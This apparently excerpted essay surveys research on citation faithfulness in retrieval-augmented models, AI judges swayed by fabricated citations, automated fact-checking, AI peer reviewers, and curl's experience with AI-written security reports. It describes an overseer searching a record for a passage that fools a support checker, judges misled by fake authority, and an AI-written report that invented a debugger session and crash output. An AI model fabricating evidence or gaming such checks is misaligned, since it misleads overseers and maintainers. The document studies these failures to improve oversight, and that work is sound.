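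These early results came from one model and lacked a comparison run without added words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with that comparison in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They gave a model five passages and required one citation per sentence. Then they took four consecutive words from a cited sentence, added them to the end of another passage and ran the model again.

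In one case, the model said that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and correctly cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave essentially the same answer but now cited the cartoon, even though the Ledger article was still available.

The comparison showed that the raw figures can mislead. When the altered passage was one the model had already cited for another sentence, the model cited it again 79 to 90% of the time. Without the added words, it had cited the passage 100% of the time, because the researchers had selected only passages the model cited. A stricter count, which included only citations for the particular claim the researchers had copied, gave an effect of 11 to 20 percentage points.

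The main test used passages that the model had not cited. Without the added words, the citation rate for the copied claim was zero, so the researchers could attribute any such citations to the added words. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, and three search agents that other groups had built from it by reinforcement learning. In that training, a model tries many answers and earns a reward when a program confirms that the final answer is right. The table shows how often the citation moved to the altered passage:

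| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan put the base model's rate on Wikipedia questions at roughly one citation in seven. Across the three sets, it was 145 of 1,123, or about one in eight. The much lower rate on web pages suggests that a model's rate on one kind of text shouldn't be assumed to hold for others.

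Training for correct answers produced no detectable improvement in faithfulness. The only statistically significant change was that R-Search's rate of unfaithful citations on web pages was three percentage points higher than the base model's. The test could easily have missed changes of less than about seven points. The result makes sense because the training rewarded correct answers and, for R-Search, search steps, but not faithful citations.

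The agents had learned to run their own searches but here received fixed passages, so they might cite more faithfully when they work as trained. Once the researchers had added the words to a passage, that passage did contain part of the answer, so a model told to answer only from the passages might reasonably move its citation there. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how often this explains the moved citations.

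The test also measures only how often four stray words can lead a model to cite the wrong passage, not how often citations are unfaithful in ordinary use. A model that answers from memory and attaches the right passage afterwards could pass the test, while one that first relied on the right passage could fail because the alteration distracted it. The true rate of unfaithful citation could therefore be higher or lower than 13%.

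### Overseers that decide first and search later

Some systems write an answer first and then search for documents to cite. Wallat and colleagues point out that such citations are unfaithful by design, since the documents can't have influenced the answer. An overseer could likewise decide that a reply is wrong and then look through the record for something to quote.

If the quotation proves the fault, this does no harm to the individual objection. The danger is that a long search makes it easier to find something that only appears to prove it. Suppose each unrelated passage has a 1% chance of fooling the support checker. An overseer with a baseless objection that cites one passage at random has a 1% chance of getting through. If it can search 100 passages for the best one, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one would fool the checker is

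1 − (1 − 0.01)<sup>100</sup> ≈ 63%

A larger record raises coverage but also gives a determined overseer more material to misuse. A stricter support checker and a second search for passages that count against the objection both reduce this problem.

Making the overseer gather evidence before it gives a verdict should also help, because the evidence can then influence the decision. It doesn't guarantee faithfulness, because the overseer may form an opinion as soon as it reads the question and then collect evidence to support it. A reader couldn't tell this from its written report.

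### How a citation changes a model's answer

A citation can also affect a reader who never checks it. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) describes *AuthorityBench*, a benchmark of 220,564 prompts that pairs true and false claims with real and fabricated citations. The claims came from general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Each citation gave only an author, a publication and a year, so the models being tested had no passage to read. Another model marked their answers as right or wrong.

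The researchers compared the error rates of seven models with and without citations:

| | Fabricated citation | Real citation |
|---|---|---|
| True claim | Errors rose in all seven models, by 3 to 22 percentage points | Errors rose in six of the seven, by 3 to 16 points |
| False claim | Errors fell in three models, rose in three and barely changed in one | Broadly the same split |

Citations increased the models' errors on true claims. Simple deference to authority would have made the models accept more claims of both kinds, so they would have made fewer errors on true claims and more on false ones. Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini also made fewer errors on false claims. The citations seem to have made these three models more likely to reject a claim whether or not it was true, which looks more like suspicion than deference. The two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini made more errors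 on both kinds of claim, which neither deference nor suspicion explains.

Khurana and colleagues conclude that citations made models less accurate overall and that every model did worst on true claims with fabricated citations. Their own data contradict the second conclusion for two models. Gemma 3 4B was wrong on 24% of true claims with fabricated citations but 42% of false claims with no citation, and DeepSeek V3.2 was wrong on 16% and 19% respectively.

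The effect was largest in general knowledge, where Llama and Claude Haiku were wrong on about 77% of true claims with fabricated citations. The comparison with real citations was also weakest in this domain. The claims came from Wikipedia and had no matching academic references, so the researchers borrowed real ones from science, medicine and law. A claim about a film could therefore cite an unrelated medical article, which gives little reason to believe it. In law, where the real citations came from the same legal material as the claims, citations usually had little effect.

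The journal's reputation hardly affected error rates, which differed by less than four percentage points between the most and least prestigious groups, with no consistent trend. It is somewhat reassuring that famous journals didn't get extra trust, but this also suggests that the models were responding to the presence of a citation rather than sensibly estimating its value.

### How far judges resist

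*AuthorityBench* tested models that answered questions, not overseers that judged someone else's work. An earlier study did test judges. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, asked models to choose between two answers, then had another model add a fake citation to one of them and asked again. Since judges sometimes change their minds for no reason, the researchers also repeated the comparison with nothing changed:

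| Judge | Same choice when nothing changed | Same choice after the fake citation |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% |
| Qwen2-72B | 90.4% | 77.9% |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5% | 86.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% |

Fake citations barely affected GPT-4-Turbo, and Claude 3.5 changed its verdicts only slightly more often with them than without them. Susceptibility therefore varies widely between judges and isn't inevitable. The small differences are uncertain because the citation test used only 150 pairs of answers and the two columns come from samples of different sizes. Ye and colleagues also found that fake web addresses swayed judges less than fake books or quotations.

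A related experiment shows why a citation might sway a judge even when it adds no evidence. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) altered a model's responses in different ways and had GPT-4o mini judge them against another model's. Making the responses sarcastic cut their score by 96%, whereas changing an important fact in each one cut it by only 13%. The judge may have lacked the knowledge to detect the errors, so this doesn't prove that it detected and ignored them. But a judge that can't check a fact has to rely on something else, which could easily be the presence of a scholarly reference.

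More recent models remain vulnerable in tests designed to mislead them. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, took 500 questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. They added fabricated citations and academic jargon to the incorrect answer and left the correct one plain. They then tried two remedies. One was a warning about false authority before the judge began. The other had the judge criticise its own verdict for bias and decide again. The table gives the share of correct choices, where guessing would score 50%:

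| Judge | Ordinary instructions | With a warning | After criticising its verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

Self-criticism corrected 28 of Claude's 106 mistakes, while the warning corrected 62. Typically, the self-critic identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, but still called the verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

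The warning's success is harder to interpret because the cited answer was wrong every time, so a judge that distrusted all citations would have scored 100%. In real oversight some citations are good, and *AuthorityBench* suggests that suspicion can make a model reject true claims. Yin and colleagues also don't report how these judges did on the same answers without the citations and jargon, so some of the mistakes may have had other causes. A fair test of the warning would put sound citations on correct answers in half of the cases and measure how often judges accept wrong answers and how often they reject correct ones.

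A safer remedy for a citation rule is to have a program look up each source first, so the judge can read the passage itself instead of guessing from an author and a date. References the program can't find can go to a separate queue before they influence the verdict.

### What a citation has to pass, and what an audit can learn

Before a citation counts in favour of an objection, a checker should confirm that the source exists and is the one the overseer was supposed to use. The checker should then confirm that the passage, read in context, supports the exact claim, and that the claim, if true, would show a fault. A true but irrelevant statement, such as one about building permits, could pass every check except the last. Until every check is complete, the citation gives someone a place to look but shouldn't add to the objection's credibility.

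The citation can count even if it is unfaithful, because the price range refutes the second-floor reply however the judge found it. But if the citation is unfaithful, readers can't learn about the overseer from its report.

Suppose two assistants each make ten similar mistakes, and the overseer reports eight of the first's and two of the second's. All ten objections quote the right passage, so an auditor who checks the citations finds nothing wrong. But the overseer may be treating the first assistant more harshly, perhaps because the second's writing style is like its own. The auditor can discover this only by also checking the work that drew no objection.

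If an overseer's citations are unfaithful, an audit can still establish whether each objection was justified, but not why the overseer raised it. Knowing whether an objection was justified is enough to correct the second-floor reply, but not to predict how the overseer will behave on new material or to find out whether it favours certain systems.

Experiments can supply some of the missing information. In the second-floor case, the judge objected only when it could see the passages. That is good evidence that the passages influenced its verdict, but it doesn't show how much passage 1 contributed. To test that, someone could delete only the price range and run the judge again.

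An organisation could test whether cited passages influence an AI overseer's objections by taking a sample of 50 objections, removing the cited passage from the record in each case, and rerunning the overseer. It should also rerun the same 50 cases with nothing removed, because some objections will disappear by chance. If 45 objections return with the passages in place and 43 return without them, the passages probably had little influence on most of the objections. Objections could also return because other passages in the record support them, so the sample should include only cases with a single supporting passage.

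## Fact-checking when no source refutes the claim

An objection can be tested by deleting the passage it cites, but only if there was a passage to cite. Professional fact-checkers often have to reject claims that no source contradicts, and a citation rule that accepted only contradicting passages would exclude most of their objections. Researchers who automate fact-checking have run into the same problem.

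### From a claim to a verdict

An automated fact-checker usually searches a collection of documents for evidence about a claim. It compares the passages it finds with the claim, gives a verdict and writes a justification. Many systems also break the claim into questions, because searching for the answers often finds evidence that searching for the claim would miss.

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) is a standard test of this process. It contains 185,445 claims made by altering sentences from Wikipedia. Annotators labelled each claim as supported, refuted or "not enough information", and for the first two labels they recorded the sentences that supported or refuted the claim. One false claim is that Telemundo is an English-language television network, which a system can refute by finding a sentence that describes Telemundo as Spanish-language. Wikipedia contains evidence against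 every refuted claim in FEVER, though refuting some of them requires combining several sentences.

*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) contains 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. Annotators turned each investigation into questions and answers, cited a web source for each answer, and gave a verdict on the claim. A different annotator then gave a verdict after seeing only the claim, questions and answers. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated the work, and the researchers dropped the claim if the verdicts differed again.

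AVeriTeC has a fourth label, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", for claims on which sources disagree and for claims that are technically true but leave out important context. In one example, Morgan Griffith said in 2020 that the United States had reduced greenhouse emissions in previous years. Emissions fell from 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017, but rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018.

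The FEVER and AVeriTeC tests both let a system report that it found nothing without showing how it searched. According to *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020), a FEVER system returns "not enough information" with no evidence attached. In AVeriTeC, "No answer could be found" is the only answer that needs no source.

### How well systems do now

In the AVeriTeC contests, a correct verdict counts only if the system also found adequate evidence. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best of seven systems scored 33%. The rules limited teams to open models, a single graphics processor and about a minute per claim, so the strongest models of 2026 would probably do better.

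No system scored above 10% on claims labelled "not enough evidence" or "conflicting". Such claims made up only about 59 of the 1,000 test claims, so teams lost little by ignoring them, and some never used those labels. People also judged a sample of the evidence the systems retrieved. When they thought it was not enough to settle the claim, the system had still called the claim supported or refuted about 70% of the time.

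Finding the right evidence is still a large part of the difficulty. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) replaced retrieved evidence with the annotators' own, and accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points. On climate claims from social media, language models did worse with the evidence they retrieved than with none.

More documents can also make it harder to recognise that the evidence is missing. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, gave a small open model the same Wikipedia-based claims with two different collections. One held only about 50 passages that annotators had marked as evidence, and the other was the whole of Wikipedia:

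| Correct verdicts | Small collection | All of Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Claims labelled supported or refuted | 101 of 128 | 101 of 128 |
| Claims labelled "not enough information" | 49 of 65 | 14 of 65 |

For 39 of the 65 claims without enough information, the small collection contained nothing on the subject, so the lack of evidence was easy for the model to detect. All of Wikipedia contained pages on the subject that did not settle the claim, and the model usually gave a firm verdict anyway. Some of those verdicts may be right, if the annotators overlooked a relevant page. But an overseer is likely to make the same mistake, citing a passage on the right subject as a contradiction when the accurate objection is that nothing supports the claim.

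Pavlíček and colleagues also came close to testing an enforced citation rule. A program checked each verdict against the judge's own assessment of the passages. For example, a "refuted" verdict stood only if the judge had marked at least one passage as refuting the claim, with a confidence of 0.6 or more. Otherwise the program changed the verdict to "not enough information". Similar rules required a "supported" verdict to cover the whole claim and a "conflicting" verdict to have evidence on both sides.

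Across ten judges that read the same evidence, these rules overturned 57 right verdicts and 57 wrong ones, so they were worthwhile only if a wrong verdict does more harm than the loss of a right one. The result varied by judge. One model lost 17 right verdicts, mostly because it often failed to report that the evidence covered the whole claim. The rules also applied to approvals, so the figures don't show how many true objections a citation rule would remove.

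Some of the overturned verdicts came from clerical errors. One claim was that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions. The judge found the sentence saying that the holiday honours those contributions and concluded that the claim was refuted, but entered "supported" as its verdict. The program detected the mismatch and replaced the verdict with "not enough information", which was also wrong. Sending the reply back to the judge for correction would have been better than discarding it.

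Another rule, which the researchers used only in their main experiment, did more damage. It required an extra check whenever a claim seemed to report what someone said. Across 293 claims, this check blocked ten verdicts, seven of which were correct. One claim about revenue that "goes to states" triggered the check because the program misidentified "states" as a verb.

### Half a million sharks

Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, studied how professionals refute false claims. They read 100 fact-checks from the websites PolitiFact and Snopes and set aside 25 that depended on such things as doctored images or scam web pages. They sorted the other 75 by the main method used:

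| How the fact-checkers rejected the claim | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Showed that the claimant's source or reasoning did not support it | 35 | 47% |
| Showed that the claimant's source was not credible, such as a satirical article | 14 | 19% |
| Found evidence that contradicted the claim itself | 20 | 27% |
| Found no trusted evidence for it | 5 | 7% |
| Relied entirely on expert statements | 1 | 1% |

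In about 65% of cases, the fact-checkers traced the claim to its basis and challenged that basis. The exact shares are uncertain because the sample is small and several fact-checks used more than one method. The sample also covers only claims that two American organisations chose to investigate.

One false claim was that half a million sharks could be killed to make the COVID-19 vaccine. Credible sources would probably have reported this if it were true. But nobody had reason to publish a statement that vaccine production would not kill sharks, so a search for contradicting evidence would probably have found nothing.

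The fact-checkers instead asked why anyone believed the claim. It was based on the idea that the vaccines contained squalene, a substance harvested from sharks. They showed that this premise was false, which left the claim without support.

This method needs what Glockner and colleagues call a source guarantee, an assurance that the evidence being challenged is the claimant's reason for making the claim. A document about squalene does not mention half a million dead sharks, so it refutes the claim about them only if squalene is why people believed it. Some people also said that a protest in the Netherlands was against COVID-19 measures, when it was against gas extraction. A correct report refutes this only if it describes the same protest.

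A system that only compares the text of a claim with documents can't establish that link. It could treat a report on gas extraction as relevant only if it had already identified the claim as a distorted account of the gas protest. Fact-checkers avoid this circularity by using context, such as the original post, the links in it or the claimant's own explanation. AVeriTeC records who made each claim and when, which gives a system some context to start from.

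Even when a system finds the source of a claim, its judge may not accept the source's unreliability as grounds for rejecting the claim. In four of the AVeriTeC claims that Pavlíček and colleagues examined, the evidence showed that the story came from a satirical or fabricated news site. The annotators counted that as a refutation, but the judge answered that there was not enough information, because the passages did not indicate whether the event had happened.

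The judge had a point that something like the story could have happened, even though a satirical article gives no reason to believe it. The story's satirical origin is enough reason not to repeat it, but only removes one reason for believing that the event occurred. The judge and the annotators therefore disagree partly about what "refuted" should mean.

### Finding somebody else's fact-check

Many early systems seemed to refute claims of this kind because they found an article in which someone had already refuted them. Researchers call this leaked evidence. It makes a system look more capable than it is, because no such article exists when a claim is first checked.

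Glockner and colleagues looked for leaks in MultiFC, a large dataset that pairs claims from fact-checking sites with Google search results. An automatic search for telltale web addresses and phrases found leaked evidence for about 70% of roughly 16,000 false claims. The leak often came from a third party. For a claim that the singer Merle Haggard had left his entire estate to an LGBT group, the evidence included a Pinterest page that called the story fake news. The researchers also read the results for 100 claims where the automatic search had detected no leak, and found leaks in 32. Only 15 had refuting evidence that existed independently of a fact-check.

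They then trained a model to predict PolitiFact's ratings from the search results, without showing it the claims. It was right 59% of the time when the results contained a detected leak, but only 23% of the time otherwise. The two groups had different mixes of ratings, so the researchers also compared leaked and unleaked evidence for the same claims, and again found that leaks helped.

Later datasets reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. For AVeriTeC, Schlichtkrull and colleagues barred annotators from using the fact-check itself as evidence and limited their searches to pages published before the claim. About 6% of answers in one part of the dataset still came from fact-checking sites, mostly because another organisation had investigated the same claim earlier. The search limit also relied on Google's publication dates, which are sometimes wrong.

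Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Credible, Unreliable or Leaked?*, trained a filter on 91,632 articles to recognise fact-checks and unreliable sources before they reach the judge. It classified 94% of articles correctly when given their full text and ratings of the websites. Such a filter is better suited to testing than to everyday use, because in everyday use an existing fact-check is valuable evidence.

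The choice of documents can also help a system if the people choosing them already know the answer. The organisers of the 2025 contest gave each system a collection of pages that were available before the claim. But they had gathered these pages partly by searching for the annotators' questions and answers, and had then added the annotators' own sources.

Tests of AI overseers can leak the answer in the same way. Suppose researchers test an overseer on an old incident and give it a record that includes the investigators' later report. The overseer can cite that report accurately and pass every citation check without showing that it could have noticed the harm at the time. Researchers should therefore remove from the record anything written after the harm came to light, including copies and summaries.

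### Evidence on both sides

A rule that requires only supporting evidence for an objection has a further weakness when the evidence is mixed. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave AI judges 150 AVeriTeC claims labelled "conflicting", along with the annotators' evidence, so the judges did not need to search. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. A panel of three models ruled the claim refuted, with an average confidence of 96%.

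The panel ruled one way on 18.7% of the conflicting claims. In almost half of these cases, one of the three judges had declined to take a side and the other two had outvoted it. Xu also tested four newer models individually. The table gives the share of conflicting claims that each model called simply supported or refuted:

| Judge | Neutral instructions | Detailed instructions | Detailed instructions, after listing the evidence | One-sided rulings made despite opposing evidence in the judge's own list |
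|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 63% | 29% | 18% | 18 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 64% | 30% | 22% | 23 of 33 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63% | 48% | 39% | 27 of 58 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 59% | 21% | 25% | 13 of 37 |

The neutral instructions only named the four labels and briefly explained them. The detailed ones described when to use "conflicting", gave three examples and told the judge not to reduce a mixed case to "refuted". They greatly improved every model's performance except that of gpt-oss-120b, which improved less.

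Three of the four judges did better when they first had to list the evidence for and against the claim. But GPT-5.6 Terra also wrongly called one-sided evidence "conflicting" more often, with the rate rising from 9% to 20%. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 still made some one-sided rulings, and in about two-thirds of these they had listed evidence against their own ruling.

In a separate test, Xu asked these two models whether the evidence contained material both for and against the claim, without asking for a verdict. They said yes, and could quote both sides, for 66% and 62% of the claims on which they had ruled one way. On claims where a one-sided ruling was correct, they said yes only 8% and 12% of the time. Failure to notice the conflict therefore explains only a minority of their one-sided rulings.

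It is less clear how many of the rulings were mistakes. Weighing evidence sometimes means deciding that one side is much stronger, and for most people "refuted" is a reasonable short answer about masks. The labels are also unreliable. When two people reviewed 20 of the claims, one judged three to be truly conflicting and the other judged two, but no claim was on both lists. The percentages therefore measure disagreement with AVeriTeC's labels, and the true error rate could be considerably lower.

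Even so, omitting the opposing evidence can do harm. A patient with lung disease who reads only that the claim is refuted will miss the qualification that matters to them. An overseer could quote only one part of this evidence, accurately, and still mislead its reader, so a citation rule should also require it to quote the best evidence against its objection. The reader can then see that evidence even if the overseer gave it too little weight.

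### Objecting to the basis of a claim

The same methods apply to the altered version of the second-floor case, in which the assistant says that a second floor costs $150 per square foot and the three passages discuss only building permits. No passage contradicts the figure. But if the assistant cited passage 2 for it, the overseer can object that passage 2 gives no price, and anyone can check this by reading the passage.

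Such an objection shows only that the figure lacks the support the assistant claimed for it, so the overseer should call it "unsupported" rather than "false". The assistant should then find a source or withdraw the figure. It should not replace $150 with another number, because the overseer has given no evidence for a different price.

An overseer often has an easier task than a journalist here, because it may have a log of the passages the assistant retrieved. But the assistant may not have taken the price from the passage it cites, so the overseer can safely say only that the passage doesn't support the price, not that the assistant misread it.

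If the assistant had relied on a satirical website, the overseer would need to cite evidence that the reply drew on the website and that the website is satirical. It should also check whether a better source supports the claim. If one does, the reply needs a new citation, but if no good source exists, the claim may need to be removed.

### Documenting a search that found nothing

If the assistant gave the $150 figure without a citation, the overseer could object only that nothing in the record supports it. This objection is legitimate when the assistant was supposed to rely on the record, and the evidence for it is that the overseer searched the record and found no support for the figure.

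Without a documented search, this kind of objection would let back in much of what a citation rule is meant to exclude, since an overseer can say "I found no support" about anything. The quality of the search also matters a great deal. Akhtar and colleagues compared several ways of searching the web for evidence on the same 20 claims. The last column below is an illustration based on Bayes' rule. It supposes that a claim has a 50% chance of being true, that true claims always have support to be found, that false ones never do, and that each kind of search finds this support as often as it found complete evidence in the comparison:

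| What the searcher typed | Complete evidence found | Chance that the claim is true after a failed search |
|---|---|---|
| The claim itself | 6 of 20 | 41% |
| Questions generated by a model | 9 of 20 | 35% |
| Questions written by annotators | 16 of 20 | 17% |
| A long list of queries, some based on the annotators' answers | 19 of 20 | 5% |

A failed search for the claim's own words is therefore very weak evidence, while a failed search with good questions is fairly strong evidence. An overseer can't use the last method because it doesn't have the answers. The rates are rough because they come from only 20 claims, and support for a true claim may be easier or harder to find than the evidence in this comparison.

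An objection that cites an absence of evidence should give the exact statement in question, the collection searched and its date, and every query used, including some that word the claim differently. It should quote the closest passage found and explain why it isn't enough to support the statement. It should also list anything the overseer couldn't open or didn't finish reading, and explain why the collection would probably contain support if the statement were true.

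For the $150 figure, the overseer could report that it read all three passages in full and looked for any price, cost or dollar amount. It might add that the closest match was a $200 permit fee in passage 2, which is not a construction cost. A second reader could confirm this in a minute. The collection is small enough to search completely, so the objection is about as strong as one backed by a quoted contradiction. It would be much weaker if the overseer had searched the web. In that case, a checker should try at least one new query before accepting that nothing exists.

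When an overseer dismisses a report of harm because it found no supporting evidence, it is especially important for the overseer to explain why such evidence would exist if the report were true. For example, if a user complains that an assistant gave dangerous medical advice, finding nothing in the logs counts against the complaint only if logging was on at the time.

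## Reviewing science, software and AI transcripts in practice

A documented search works when some collection of text should contain the evidence. What a reviewer can cite depends on the subject. A reviewer of a scientific paper can cite the paper, its references or a recalculation. A software reviewer can supply an input that makes the program fail, and a reviewer of an AI system's conduct can quote a transcript. People in all three fields already ask for such evidence. Their experience can show how a citation rule goes wrong, but without a control group it rarely shows how much the rule helps.

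### Planted errors in scientific papers

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. Each paper had one clean copy and three altered copies. An altered copy usually contained four errors: a misrepresented citation, a wrong number, a mathematical mistake and a more general fault, such as an abstract that contradicts the results. Some errors were subtle, such as a flipped sign on a minor term, and others were blatant, such as percentages that add up to more than 100. The audit covered twelve AI reviewers.

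A panel of three models decided which planted errors each review had found. The researchers measured false alarms on the clean copies. One model picked out the definite objections. Models then read the cited papers to check objections about citations, Python code recalculated numbers, and algebra software tested the mathematics. A person checked the panel's decisions for only one paper, and nobody checked the decisions about false alarms by hand.

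Most systems raised few false alarms. Leaving aside two small models trained on old reviews, every system had a false-alarm rate below 9% in astrophysics. In machine learning, six of nine systems stayed below 10%, and the worst reached 22.7%. But the rate varied by type of objection. Among the stronger systems, mathematical objections were false 30% of the time in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% for general objections. Mathematical objections made up half of all false alarms in both fields.

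Mathematics is one of the easiest subjects to check, which makes this result surprising but may also help explain it. Software can prove a mathematical objection wrong, whereas a panel may be unable to settle a general complaint. The researchers set aside points that were open to interpretation, and they counted unsettled objections as ambiguous, not false. A reviewer can therefore keep its false-alarm rate low by making objections that nobody can refute. The algebra software that judged the mathematical objections is also part of Skepthical, a reviewer the same researchers built, so the comparison may favor Skepthical.

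The researchers also compared two prompts. One was a single sentence asking for a referee report, and the other gave 978 lines of instructions. The table shows the share of planted errors found:

| Reviewer | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, long prompt | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
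| Claude Code (Opus 4.7 with tools) | 28.8% | 61.0% | 34.4% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

The long prompt had mixed effects on false alarms. In machine learning, it raised the false-alarm rate of all three models that worked without tools. In astrophysics, it raised Claude's rate from 1.0% to 5.2% but lowered GPT-5.5's from 8.7% to 3.4%. The increases may have occurred partly because the long prompt roughly halved the number of general objections, which are rarely false.

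The results for Claude Code are more encouraging. The long prompt more than doubled the share of errors it found and lowered its false-alarm rate in both fields. With the short prompt, it read the astrophysics papers and replied without running code, although it could have, while with the long prompt it wrote and ran 21 multi-line Python scripts. But the long prompt also described what to look for, so gathering evidence may account for only part of the gain.

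Telling an overseer to gather evidence doesn't ensure that it will. Claude Code could download cited papers, but its logs from the astrophysics runs show that it never did. Skepthical, which has to retrieve them, found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, compared with 26.7% for Claude Code with the long prompt. In machine learning, Skepthical found 53.3% and Claude Code 60.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the models already knew the machine learning literature well enough to judge many citations from memory. By their count, general knowledge of the field could expose 14 of the 45 citation errors in machine learning, but only four of 45 in astrophysics.

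This supports requiring overseers to retrieve sources when they review unfamiliar material, although Skepthical also combines models from three companies, which could explain some of its lead. Even with the cited papers, Skepthical missed about half of the citation errors. Giving an overseer more evidence therefore only partly helps if it reads that evidence badly.

Planted errors must also be ones that someone can locate, so the audit doesn't measure how well these systems judge whether a result is important or whether an experiment lacks a necessary control.

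### What baseless criticism looks like

In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied reviews that misstate the paper. They call a claim in a review hallucinated if the paper contradicts it or does not support it, and they leave out matters of opinion. For example, a reviewer might complain that a paper lacks a comparison it actually contains. *HalluPeer* sorts these claims into nine broad kinds: wrong numbers, wrong names, findings credited to the wrong source, separate facts wrongly joined together, overgeneralisation, exaggeration, faulty reasoning, mistakes about time, and misread context.

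In one study, a model inserted errors into human-written reviews of machine learning papers, and other models tried to detect them. GPT-5.2 flagged 89% of the altered reviews, but its overall accuracy was only 58%. With equal numbers of altered and unaltered reviews, that means it also flagged about 73% of the unaltered ones. Its accuracy on single sentences was 80%. Four tools designed to compare statements with a source were barely better than chance on whole reviews. A checker should therefore examine one objection at a time instead of giving a verdict on a whole report.

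Training a model on the altered reviews helped considerably, but it still raised many false alarms. In 1,161 real reviews, people identified 20 hallucinated claims. A trained version of Qwen3-32B caught all 20 but had a false-positive rate of 22.1%. If that rate applies to whole reviews, the model raised roughly 250 false alarms, and only about 7% of its flags were correct.

Some false alarms occurred when a reviewer repeated an exaggerated claim from the paper and the detector attributed it to the reviewer. A citation rule would make such quotations more common, so a checker needs to separate the quoted words from the objection to them.

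An organisation that adopted Lin and colleagues' definition as a citation rule would also lose valid objections that depend on other research, because the paper under review would not support them. Many of the limitations that AI critics missed in *Tree-of-Concerns* depended on other research.

### Demonstrating a software flaw

Someone who reports a security flaw is objecting that an attacker could exploit the code. Software maintainers often want a reproducer, which is an input or script they can run themselves to trigger the flaw.

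Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations. In his slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) dissects an AI-written report that seemed to demonstrate a vulnerability. The report named a faulty function and included a debugger session and the contents of the processor's registers after a crash. But the function didn't exist, the program didn't crash, and the AI had made up the debugger session and register contents.

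A pasted crash log is only a claim that a crash happened. A reproducer is useful as evidence only if a maintainer can run it and someone does, which takes time. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, explains that several members of a seven-person team usually help assess a report, over hours or days. They confirm only a small fraction of reports as vulnerabilities.

Before 2026, curl tried several ways to discourage baseless AI reports. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, the project asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Bans failed because people could open new accounts. Public shaming worked to some extent. In early 2026, curl stopped paying for reports. It had previously paid between $500 and $10,000 for each confirmed flaw.

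In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring, even though AI had played some part in all of the hundreds of recent reports. Many now came with good reproducers. But curl had stopped paying for reports shortly before, and AI models had improved over the same period. Without a similar project where only one of these things changed, nobody can tell how much the reproducers contributed to the decline.

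They clearly didn't settle whether a flaw mattered. In November, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities with reproducers. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The report that was completely wrong had the problem backwards, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described.

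Of the service's objections, 91% identified something in the code that needed fixing, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. Judging a fault's danger requires knowing how people use the program and what an attacker could gain, which a reproducer doesn't show. Stenberg observes that AI tends to find faults no user has ever run into. The maintainers had also recently raised their standard for calling something a vulnerability, so they might have confirmed more of the 45 a year earlier. A citation rule for security reports should therefore require evidence of both the fault and its claimed severity.

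True but minor objections also take time to review, which the filter example ignored by counting only false alarms. In September 2025, curl received three or four security reports a week. During a surge in October 2026, it received about ten a day, according to Stenberg's weekly report of 24 October. Stenberg notes in his slides that better reports take longer to process, presumably because maintainers can't dismiss them at a glance.

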